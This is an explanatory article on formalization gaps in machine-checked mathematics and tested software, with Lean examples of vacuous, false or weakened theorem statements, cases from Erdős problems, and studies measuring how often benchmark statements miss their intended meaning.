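# Formalization gaps in machine-checked proofs and test-verified code

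## What a proof checker or a test suite confirms

A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in a language precise enough for a program to check every step, and a programmer can run new code against tests. The proof checker compares the proof with the theorem as written, and the test suite compares the code's output with the output each test calls for. Neither check shows whether the statement or the tests match what people wanted. A formalization gap is a difference between what people meant and what the checked statement, specification or test suite requires. Such gaps are easy to miss because the computer can report success whether or not there is a gap.

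### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A proof assistant is a program for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Lean Language Reference's *Introduction* describes Lean's aim as combining a small logical core, which other people could reimplement independently, with the convenience of automatic tools. Lean's users share a library called Mathlib, which held 283,067 theorems in July 2026, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

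Take the claim that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. In Lean it looks roughly like this:

`theorem prime_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 2 < p) : Odd p := ...`

Everything before the `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces a natural number `p`, assumes that `p` is prime and greater than 2, and concludes that `p` is odd. The proof goes where the dots are. On paper, one could argue that if `p` were even, 2 would divide it, so `p`, being prime, would have to be 2, which the second assumption rules out. In Lean, the user usually writes the proof as a series of commands called tactics, which can, for example, split an argument into cases or search the library for a useful fact.

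Tactics can be long, complicated programs, and they can have bugs. These bugs do little harm because a tactic only produces a proof term, a complete derivation in Lean's core language. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each finished proof, then checks that term. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so this check resembles a compiler's check that a function meant to return a number does return one. According to the Lean manual, the kernel does nothing except check proof terms, so a mistake in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system. The same is true of an AI system that writes proofs. However often it makes mistakes, the kernel will reject the invalid proofs, unless the kernel itself has a defect, which does happen.

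The kernel cannot check whether a statement is the intended one. The lecture notes give an example in which someone types `p = 4` instead of `2 < p`, with a short proof that Lean accepts. No prime number equals 4, so the theorem is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold. Logicians call such a statement vacuous, and this one establishes nothing about primes.

### Specifications, tests and oracles

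In software, the counterpart of a theorem's statement is a specification, a precise description of what a program must do. Programmers have used proof assistants to prove that some critical systems meet their specifications, but far more often they write tests. Each test runs the program on one chosen input and checks the result.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test's result is right. It may be a stored answer, such as 51 for the input 17 × 3, an older, trusted program, a general property that every output should have, or a person looking at the screen. A weak oracle accepts some wrong behaviour. The weakest in common use checks only that the program did not crash.

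People also use tests to score AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes SWE-bench, a standard software engineering benchmark, as giving a model a real codebase and a real bug report and asking for a change that fixes the issue and passes the project's own tests. A high score therefore depends on what those tests check.

### From intention to reported claim

Several steps lie between what someone has in mind and the announcement that a computer has checked it, and each can go wrong independently.

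| Link | In mathematics | In software | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to informal text | A mathematician writes a conjecture in a paper | A user or manager writes down what the program should do | People |
| Informal text to formal statement or tests | Someone translates the sentence into Lean | Someone writes a specification or a set of tests | People |
| Formal statement or tests to proof or code | The kernel checks the proof against the statement | A checker compares a proof about the code with the specification, or a test run compares outputs with what the oracle allows | The machine |
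| Passed check to reported claim | "The conjecture is true" | "The program works" | People |

The machine checks only the third link. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe nearly the same chain for the problem sets researchers use to grade AI provers. They call the kernel's position in the chain the trust boundary, and people must validate everything on either side of it by other means. Errors can exist before translation. In ProverBench, a set of 325 Lean problems, they found one whose source text swaps two variables in the formula for an equation's solutions, so even a faithful translation of that text is false.

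The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means, and lists increasingly strict checks for the first. For the strictest, a person writes the statement in a trusted file, apart from the proof. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that the theorem it proves is identical to the one in the trusted file. The manual reserves this procedure for high-risk cases where the proof may be malicious, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among them. It also lists the assumptions that remain after this check, including that the person who wrote the trusted file made no mistake in the statement.

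### A sorting function

Sorting illustrates the gap in both settings. Suppose a programmer wants a function f that sorts lists of whole numbers, and specifies that "the output is in order". Formally, this means that for every input list L, the output f(L) = [y₁, y₂, …, yₖ] satisfies yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for each i from 1 to k − 1.

A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list is useless, but it meets the specification for all inputs. Here k is 0, so there are no neighbouring numbers to compare, and the condition holds. A valid proof of this is about a line long, and any proof assistant will accept it.

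Testing is no better if the oracle checks only the same condition. The programmer can run the function on a million random lists and every output will be in order, so adding more tests does not make up for the weak oracle.

Suppose the programmer uses stored answers instead: (3, 1, 2) should give (1, 2, 3), and (9, 4) should give (4, 9). The empty-list function fails both tests. But a function that sorts its input and also deletes duplicates passes both, along with every other test whose input has no repeated number. Given (2, 1, 2), it returns (1, 2) when it should return (1, 2, 2). This time the oracle is correct for every case tested, but the tests miss the error because none of their inputs contains a duplicate.

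The repair is to require also that the output be a rearrangement of the input, meaning that every number occurs in f(L) exactly as many times as in L. The empty-list function then fails on the one-element list (5), and the function that deletes duplicates fails on (2, 1, 2). For lists of whole numbers, the two conditions together determine the output for every input, because a list has only one rearrangement in ascending order.

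The repair is easy to get slightly wrong. Someone might write "the output contains the same numbers as the input" and formalize it as "a number occurs in the output if and only if it occurs in the input." The formal version ignores how many times each number occurs, although it sounds equivalent to the English. The function that deletes duplicates satisfies it, so a programmer could prove that function correct for all inputs.

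The repaired specification still doesn't cover everything a user might care about. It puts no limit on running time, so a function that tries one rearrangement after another until it finds an ordered one satisfies both conditions, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. It also doesn't fix the order of items that tie. If e-mails are sorted by sender, two messages from the same sender can come out in either order, and a user who expected them to stay in date order will call that a bug. Whether the specification is good enough depends on what the function is for, which is not part of the specification.

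### Every input, or only the cases run

Proofs are still less fallible than tests, because a proof covers every input that the stated claim covers, not just the cases that someone ran.

The University of Texas paper *Program Verification* shows how a short argument can cover infinitely many inputs. Its example program computes the factorial N₀!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N₀. The program keeps two numbers, A and N, which start at 1 and N₀. While N is not zero, it multiplies A by N and lowers N by one. Proving the program correct requires a fact that remains true after each pass through the loop, such as A × N! = N₀!. This equation holds at the start, because 1 × N₀! = N₀!. Each pass preserves it, because (A × N) × (N − 1)! = A × N!. When N reaches zero, A = N₀!, because 0! = 1. These three steps prove the result correct for every nonnegative integer, whereas testing the program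 on 0, 1 and 5 would confirm it only for those inputs.

Tests can rarely cover every possible input. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, around 3.4 × 10³⁸. A program's behavior can also change abruptly between tested inputs. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares testing software with test-driving a car that runs beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs very well but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence", a line that Abramson and Pike (2011) use as an epigraph in *When Formal Systems Kill*.

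Donald Knuth once warned that he had only proved some of his own code correct, not tried it. The factorial program in the Texas paper shows why such a warning can be needed. The paper's claim holds "provided the program terminates", so a program that ran forever would also satisfy it. The proof also assumes that numbers can grow without limit. On a machine that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, 12! fits but 13! does not, so the program returns a wrong answer for 13 even though every step of the proof is right.

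### The objections of 1979 and 1988

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer wrote about this distance between a program on paper and a program in a machine. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, he argued that people can prove things about algorithms, because algorithms are logical structures, but not about programs, because programs are causal models of those structures. He concluded that verification could not completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. Paulson replies that people prove theorems about models of the physical world all the time and use the results to land spacecraft. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that proof makes testing unnecessary, and the people who verify software do not behave as if they believed that. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein how his colleagues test seL4, an operating system core with a full correctness proof.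 Among other things, they run tests on the proved code to confirm that the interface it offers to other programs is the one they intended, which the proof does not establish.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, replies more briefly that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. Any program can be proved in one step to meet a specification logically equivalent to "true", so verification is possible. This refutation works, but it also shows how little readers learn from the word "verified" until they read the specification.

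De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians do not come to believe a theorem by checking a formal derivation. They explain the proof to colleagues, referee it, restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Percy Heawood found the flaw in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture eleven years after it was published. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to read, so they could not go through the same process or raise anyone's confidence. Leslie Lamport wrote a *Letter to the Editor* in response, and later said that the paper contained some excellent observations but that its conclusions about verification were wrong.

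Lamport's side now has the stronger argument about the proof itself. Nobody needs to read a derivation for errors of logic if a small and well-examined kernel has checked it. But De Millo and colleagues opened their paper with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question of how anyone can show that a precise definition and a vague intuitive idea are the same. No kernel can settle this, and Rosser held that "intuition is the final authority". The social process that De Millo and colleagues described is still the only way to check that a formal statement matches the intention behind it, and it requires people to read the statement.

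### Proofs and code too long to read

Unreadable proofs were a problem for software in 1979, and AI has since brought them to mathematics. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts its length at 13 million lines. Someone reading a line every second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the humans wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents wrote and checked the statements of the intermediate theorems, 29,511 theorems in all.

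This is less of a concern for Fermat's theorem because its statement is short and uses only basic arithmetic. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, and comparator confirmed that the proved statement matches the one already in Mathlib. The final result still follows if an intermediate theorem's content differs from what its name suggests, but anyone who later reuses that theorem because of its name could be misled.

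Ordinary software has no such line. A description of what a large program should do may take hundreds of pages, if anyone has written one, and a reviewer who reads only the tests has to work out from them what the program is for. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

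## How a formal theorem can say the wrong thing

A misformalization is a formal statement that the proof assistant accepts but that differs in meaning from the informal statement it is supposed to express. A formal statement with the same meaning is faithful. Before Lean checks a proof, its type checker confirms that the parts of the statement fit together. It would reject the claim that a set of points is a prime number, for example, but it accepts many statements that are wrong.

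### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

The extreme value theorem, from first-year calculus, says that a continuous function on a closed interval [a, b] attains a maximum there. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, notes that a translator must decide whether a has to be at most b, whether the function is defined on the whole number line or only on the interval, and how to write "attains a maximum" in symbols.

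A slightly more general version replaces the interval with any compact set K, which for real numbers means a set that is closed and bounded. A faithful Lean statement looks like this:

`theorem evt (K : Set ℝ) (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) : ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

The hypotheses are that K is compact and nonempty and that f is continuous on K. The conclusion is that there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

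Without the hypothesis `(hne : K.Nonempty)`, the statement is false. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it because it has no points where continuity could fail, but the conclusion requires a point x in K. On paper, hardly anyone would notice the omission, because nobody looks for the maximum of a function on an empty set. In the interval version, the same mistake is leaving out a ≤ b. If a = 3 and b = 1, no number is both at least 3 and at most 1.

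For the third version, put the hypothesis back and swap the two quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every":

`∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

The faithful version needs a single x that works for every y. The swapped version lets each y have its own x, so x = y always works, because f(y) ≤ f(y). The proof takes one line and never uses the continuity of f or the compactness of K. The swapped conclusion even holds for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where f has no maximum.

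All three versions pass the type checker. The first is a real theorem, the second is false and the third is trivial.

Putting "there is" first has the opposite effect. A function f is continuous at a point a if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list "there is a δ such that for every ε" among the errors to look for. One δ then has to work for every ε, however small, so f must be constant near a, and even f(x) = x would count as discontinuous.

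### Missing and contradictory hypotheses

Missing hypotheses turn up in real problem sets too. A 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad problem takes 997 points in the plane, colours the midpoint of every pair red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, first stated it roughly as follows:

`theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) : (red_points points).card ≥ 1991`

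The hypothesis assigns a point of the plane to each of 997 labels, but two labels can share a point. If all the labels share one, there is a single red point and the theorem is false. The maintainers later added a hypothesis that different labels have different points. They also corrected the definition of `red_points`, which had allowed a point to be paired with itself. The midpoint of such a pair is the point itself, so all 997 starting points counted as red. If the maintainers had added only the missing hypothesis, the theorem would have been true but easier than the Olympiad problem.

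Hypotheses can also contradict each other. Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite repeating word W whose smallest period is N, meaning that N is the smallest number of places by which one can shift the word and leave it unchanged. An early Lean version expressed "smallest" like this:

`(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')`

The hypothesis requires that no N′ smaller than N be a period of W. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean and the hypothesis is always false.

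If hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. Suppose they imply both P and not-P, and let Q be any claim. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true. Since P is also false, Q must be true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that used the zero period in this way, without doing any of the combinatorics. Lean correctly accepted it. The fix is to write `0 < N'` as well as `N' < N`.

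### Dropped halves and empty definitions

Some problems have two parts, and a translator can lose one. The sixth problem of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad gives the side lengths a, b and c of a triangle. It asks for a proof that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0, and then asks when the two sides are equal. A widely used Lean version in miniF2F, a set of 488 Olympiad-level problems, ended here:

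`0 ≤ a^2 * b * (a - b) + b^2 * c * (b - c) + c^2 * a * (c - a)`

A later version names the long expression `d` and adds `d = 0 ↔ (a = b ∧ b = c)`, so the solver must also prove that equality holds exactly when the triangle is equilateral. In another miniF2F problem, the original task is to find f(4, 1981) for a recursively defined function f. One Lean version states only a rule for getting f(4, y + 1) from f(4, y). That rule is a step towards the answer, but a solver can prove it without computing the value.

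A statement also depends on the definitions of the words in it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave an example in Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) on the Lean users' forum. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, says that two numbers attached to an elliptic curve are equal. At the time, Mathlib had elliptic curves but defined neither number. Someone in a hurry to state the conjecture might fill the hole with placeholders:

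`def analyticRank (E : WeierstrassCurve ℚ) : ℕ := 0`

`def algebraicRank (E : WeierstrassCurve ℚ) : ℕ := 0`

`theorem bsd (E : WeierstrassCurve ℚ) : analyticRank E = algebraicRank E := rfl`

The proof `rfl` works when both sides are the same by definition, and here both are 0. A reader who looks only at the last line sees what looks like a complete proof of a famous conjecture. Lean's official marker for unfinished work, `sorry`, triggers a warning, but a definition that returns 0 does not. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a formalization system whose standard check rejects any file that contains `sorry` or fails to compile, and reports that even this check does not guarantee a faithful statement.

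A familiar name can also lose its meaning by accident. In one of Ma's examples, an AI system writes `pi` where Mathlib's name for the constant is `Real.pi`. Lean has a feature that turns some undeclared names into new variables, so it can treat `pi` as an arbitrary number without raising an error. The theorem is then about every number instead of π. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the feature off in benchmark files.

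Sometimes a term has two good definitions, and the truth of the claim depends on which one the translator picks. For example, "the integral of sin(x)/x from 1 to infinity exists" is true if it means that the integral from 1 to R approaches a limit as R grows, but false if it means that the function is Lebesgue integrable, because that requires the integral of |sin(x)/x| to be finite.

### What Lean does with 2 − 3 and 2/0

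Lean gives an answer to some calculations that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. In the natural numbers, which start at 0, 2 − 3 = 0. In the real numbers, 2/0 = 0 and √(−1) = 0. `deriv f x`, Mathlib's expression for the derivative of f at x, equals 0 wherever f has no derivative.

The basic reason, according to Ma, is that a function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. A library could leave 2/0 undefined by making division take a third input, a proof that the denominator is not zero, but users would then have to supply a proof every time they wrote a fraction. Mathlib instead returns 0 and puts the condition in the theorems that need it. Its theorem that (a/b) × b = a requires b ≠ 0. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c needs no condition, because both sides are 0 when c = 0. This does not make Lean inconsistent, because 2/0 = 0 is just a choice of value and Mathlib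 has no theorem that (2/0) × 0 = 2.

These conventions do change what a statement means, and the formula usually looks the same as it does on paper. Calculus students learn that a function whose derivative is 0 everywhere is constant. Someone might write this as:

`theorem const (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h : ∀ x, deriv f x = 0) : ∀ x y, f x = f y`

The step function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 from 0 onwards has derivative 0 everywhere except at 0, where it jumps and has no derivative. `deriv` returns 0 there by convention, so the function satisfies the theorem's hypothesis at every point. It is not constant, so the theorem is false. The statement needs an extra hypothesis that f is differentiable, which the textbook version assumes without stating. Mathlib also has `HasDerivAt f 0 x`, which means that the derivative exists at x and is 0.

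Natural-number subtraction causes the same trouble when a translator picks the wrong number type. FormalMath, a set of 5,560 Lean problems, contains a comparison of two sets:

`{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂ {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}`

The first set is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. The second set contains the values of b² − 4b + 5 for positive b. In ordinary arithmetic, b = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives 2, 1, 2, 5, 10, so the second set is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and contains the first, as the source problem claims. In Lean's natural numbers, 1 − 4, 4 − 8 and 9 − 12 are all 0, so b = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5. The second set is then {5, 10, 17, …}, and the first set contains it, which is the reverse of the claim. Using integers instead of natural numbers would have avoided this.

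In another FormalMath problem, the same choice of type makes the hypothesis contradictory. The source takes a sequence a₁, a₂, … in which, for every positive n, the terms whose index divides n add up to 2ⁿ, and asks for a proof that n divides aₙ. The Lean hypothesis says "for every natural number n", which includes 0. Mathlib's list of divisors of 0 is empty, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ = 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, and the theorem is vacuous. Checking only whether Lean could prove the theorem would not reveal this error.

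### Too weak and too strong

One statement is stronger than another if the first implies the second. An error can make a statement stronger or weaker, depending on where it occurs. Removing a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, because the conclusion must hold in more cases, and often it doesn't. Removing part of the conclusion makes the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that omissions typically make a problem easier. Dropping half of a problem does, but the omission in their 997-point example makes the problem harder. The effect of dropping a condition also depends on where it appears in the statement. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup in which every element's order is a power of p.) The Lean version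 in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, asks only for some number p. Because the solver has to show that a suitable p exists, dropping the condition on p allows more candidates. With p = 1, the subgroup contains only the identity, and the theorem is trivial. Requiring p to be prime would not be enough, since 5 does not divide 312 and p = 5 gives the same one-element subgroup.

In a benchmark, errors that make statements unprovable lower the scores, while errors that weaken statements raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with mechanically proven defects, all of them unprovable as written, and gave them to two AI provers, which solved none. After they corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other two. In ProofNet, where the errors had mostly weakened the statements, corrections lowered the scores. An overall pass rate can look reasonable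 because the two effects partly cancel.

If the formal version of an open conjecture is too weak, a prover may prove it, and people may wrongly report the conjecture as solved. If the formal version is too strong and false, a prover may find a counterexample, and people may wrongly report the conjecture as refuted. For example, the extreme value theorem is false without its "nonempty" hypothesis, so a proof checker would accept a refutation of that version.

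Two formal statements can be provably equivalent and still mean different things to a mathematician. Any two provable statements are provably equivalent, since one can prove each of them without using the other. The extreme value theorem is therefore equivalent to its trivial version with the quantifiers swapped. This is a problem for definitions of faithfulness based on provable equivalence to the intended claim. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses roughly this definition, comparing a formal statement with the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. It rightly tests both directions, because a statement that is too strong still implies the intended one. Its software gives Lean's automatic tactics 30 seconds for each comparison, which is usually too little to prove a hard theorem from scratch, but one of those tactics searches Mathlib, which already contains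 the extreme value theorem.

### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand unsolved problems in papers, talks and problem collections. In 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a website to collect them. Erdős sometimes stated a problem unclearly, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom worked out the most sensible version. Google DeepMind's separate project, Formal Conjectures, collects Lean statements of these and other open problems.

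In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. Aristotle produced a complete proof within hours. People on social media reported that an AI had solved a problem open for about 30 years on its own.

The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) over every d in the set is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of numbers in the set, with each power of each number used at most once.

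The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does (3⁰ = 4⁰ = 7⁰ = 1), the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. In order of size, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and so on. Suppose the powers so far add up to S and can make every total from 0 to S. If the next power x is at most S + 1, then adding x to those totals gives every total up to S + x. So it is enough to show that x never exceeds S + 1. For each base d, the powers of d that come before x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so summing over all the bases gives S ≥ x − 1. The powers can therefore make every whole number, not just the large ones.

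The harder version allows only powers with exponent at least k, where k ≥ 1, and requires the starting numbers to have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins at 3 or later, so no sum gives 1 or 2, and the argument above fails at its first step.

In Nguyễn's thread, Bloom wrote that Erdős had asked both versions. The harder one comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, and the easier one from two fairly obscure problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. Aristotle proved the easier one. Bloom called the result a correct proof of a problem that Erdős had asked "in at least one source" and said it was about as hard as a mathematics competition problem. He doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the problem before.

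It is uncertain what Erdős meant in 1997. Bloom suggested that Erdős may have had the harder problem in mind and written it down wrongly, but called this pure speculation. Bloom also noted, as a reason for doubt, that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős could have meant to ask the easy question.

According to Bloom, the change that made the problem easy was already in Erdős's published text before anyone put it on a website or translated it into Lean. This explains the case better than the account of Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who cite Alexeev's blog post *Formalization of Erdős problems* (December 2025) and describe a misformalization that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. Buzzard also suspected an issue in DeepMind's Lean statement, and before Bloom commented he had asked for an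 expert to confirm that it matched Erdős's idea. But even a faithful translation of the 1997 text would have been easy to prove. If Erdős intended the harder problem, the gap was between his intention and his own words.

### Problems 56, 480 and 75

The formal statements of other Erdős problems had simpler errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that AI systems working on the list exposed a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a wrong variable in problem 480. Problem 480 is whether, for any infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy |xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n). The formal statement needed the condition n ≠ 0 but had m ≠ 0 instead. When n = 0, the left side is |xₘ − xₘ| = 0. The right side is a division by 0, which is normally undefined but equals 0 in Lean. The inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, so every pair (m, 0) with m ≠ 0 is a solution and the statement is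 trivially true.

The same trouble occurs without Lean. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of its answers. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 solved a different reading of the problem, often a trivial one. Most of these misreadings arose because a term had more than one accepted meaning and nobody had told Aletheia which conventions Bloom's site follows. A few came from errors on the site or in Erdős's own papers.

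In an appendix, Feng and colleagues describe problem 75, where the error was much harder to see. The problem concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of infinitely many points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. The problem asks for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, whose finite pieces are easy to colour. Specifically, for every ε > 0, each sufficiently large finite piece with n points must contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

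Aletheia found a correct answer using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every subgraph with n vertices needs at most about log log n colours. The most common colour in such a subgraph covers at least n/(log log n + 3) vertices, which is more than n^(1−ε) for large n. No two of these vertices are joined, because they have the same colour.

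The proof was sound and the problem was not trivial, but Erdős had misstated his own problem in a 1995 paper. The website had copied the question accurately from that paper, so comparing the two could not have revealed the error. Feng and colleagues learned of it only after consulting outside experts. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers. The correction they print for a stronger form of the question requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points as well as chromatic number ℵ₁. A different DeepMind model had answered the stronger form with a graph that has more than ℵ₁ points, so its answer fits the flawed wording but not the intended one.

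In Asher's thread *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), Joseph Myers thought that formal proofs could have helped separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 technically correct ones, but would have done much less to show whether those 63 proved anything interesting. Kevin Barreto, one of the mathematicians on the project, wrote in the same thread that he had pushed for autoformalization, the use of AI to translate the mathematics into Lean. The team rejected the idea because checking that the statements were right would have taken too much effort.

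## How often formal statements miss the intended meaning

Misformalizations are hard to recognize and count because most theorems have no official Lean version to compare a translation with, and two faithful translations can look nothing alike. The easiest check is whether a statement compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well formed, but the false and trivial versions of the extreme value theorem compile too. Researchers also ask experts, prove two versions equivalent, translate the Lean back into English or use an AI judge. These methods can produce very different results for the same translations.

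### Expert readers

The most trusted way to check a formal statement is for a mathematician who knows Lean to compare it with the original. *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for the 1,966 exercises in *Abstract Algebra*, a graduate textbook by Dummit and Foote. One mathematician rewrites the exercise as a claim that makes sense without the rest of the book and prepares a Lean version, sometimes by editing an AI draft. A second mathematician then compares the rewritten claim with the Lean version. The AI drafts took little human effort, but checking was the slowest and subtlest part of the project. So far, 430 exercises have passed.

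Experts also disagree. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (*Beyond Compilation*, 2026) had three reviewers score AI translations of textbook theorems. In one theorem, any nonempty set of real n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but lacks the identity. The reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2.

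Pairs of reviewers agreed about whether a translation was faithful in 76% to 91% of cases on a random sample. They agreed in only 70% to 75% of cases on a harder set of 69 translations, all of which an AI judge had rejected. Most of the reviewers accepted two of these 69 despite errors that Lean can confirm. One of the two omitted the hypothesis a ≤ b, which made the statement false.

### Proofs of equivalence

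Once an expert has confirmed one Lean version of a theorem, a computer can try to prove that another version is equivalent to it. Zhang and colleagues did this for 40 confirmed translations and 183 other versions of the same theorems, all of which AI judges had accepted. Their method, BEq, tries to prove each version from the other. It also checks that each proof uses the version it starts from, because without this check any two provable theorems would trivially count as equivalent.

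BEq proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent. For the other 70 it found no proof within its limits, which doesn't show that the versions differ. It succeeded on all 46 pairs that were identical after a program standardized how they were written, but on only 67 of the 137 pairs that still differed, where people need the check more. Mohammad and Sheikh point out another limitation, which is that two versions can follow different conventions without affecting what Lean can prove from them.

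### Back-translation and AI judges

In back-translation, one AI model turns the Lean statement into English and another compares this English with the original. The developers of Herald, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean, used back-translation to report an accuracy of about 97% on miniF2F. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, repeated the measurement with a newer model doing the comparison, and had Lean experts check the translations as well. They did the same for Kimina, another translator. On the original test problems they found:

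| Translator | Attempts per problem | Faithful according to the AI judge | Faithful according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt the judge was too strict, and with 128 it was far too lenient toward Herald. More attempts give a judge more chances to accept a bad translation. If it wrongly accepts one bad translation in 20, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of 128 bad translations more than 99% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the experts looked only at the first attempt that compiled, while the judge apparently could choose from all the attempts.

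Back-translation can also hide an error. If a Lean statement uses natural numbers where it should use integers, b² − 4b + 5 has the wrong values for small b. But an English version of the statement will probably contain the same formula as the original problem, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

An AI judge can also read the Lean directly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, asking about each of six kinds of error separately and using earlier bug reports and corrections as the answer key. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but about three out of four of its warnings were false alarms (a precision of 0.24). Overall, 54.6% of its answers were right, barely better than a coin toss. Some of the false alarms may have been real errors reported under the wrong heading. It did best on wrong definitions and missing conditions and worst on mistakes in the original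 problems, followed closely by translations that leave nothing out but misstate the claim. An expert could use such a judge to decide what to read first, but counting its warnings would greatly overestimate the number of errors.

### 4,833 warnings in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also wrote programs that look for error-prone patterns, such as a division with nothing nearby to guarantee a nonzero denominator. They ran these programs on 13 variants of five Lean benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of the warnings, the programs also proved a defect mechanically, for example with a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other.

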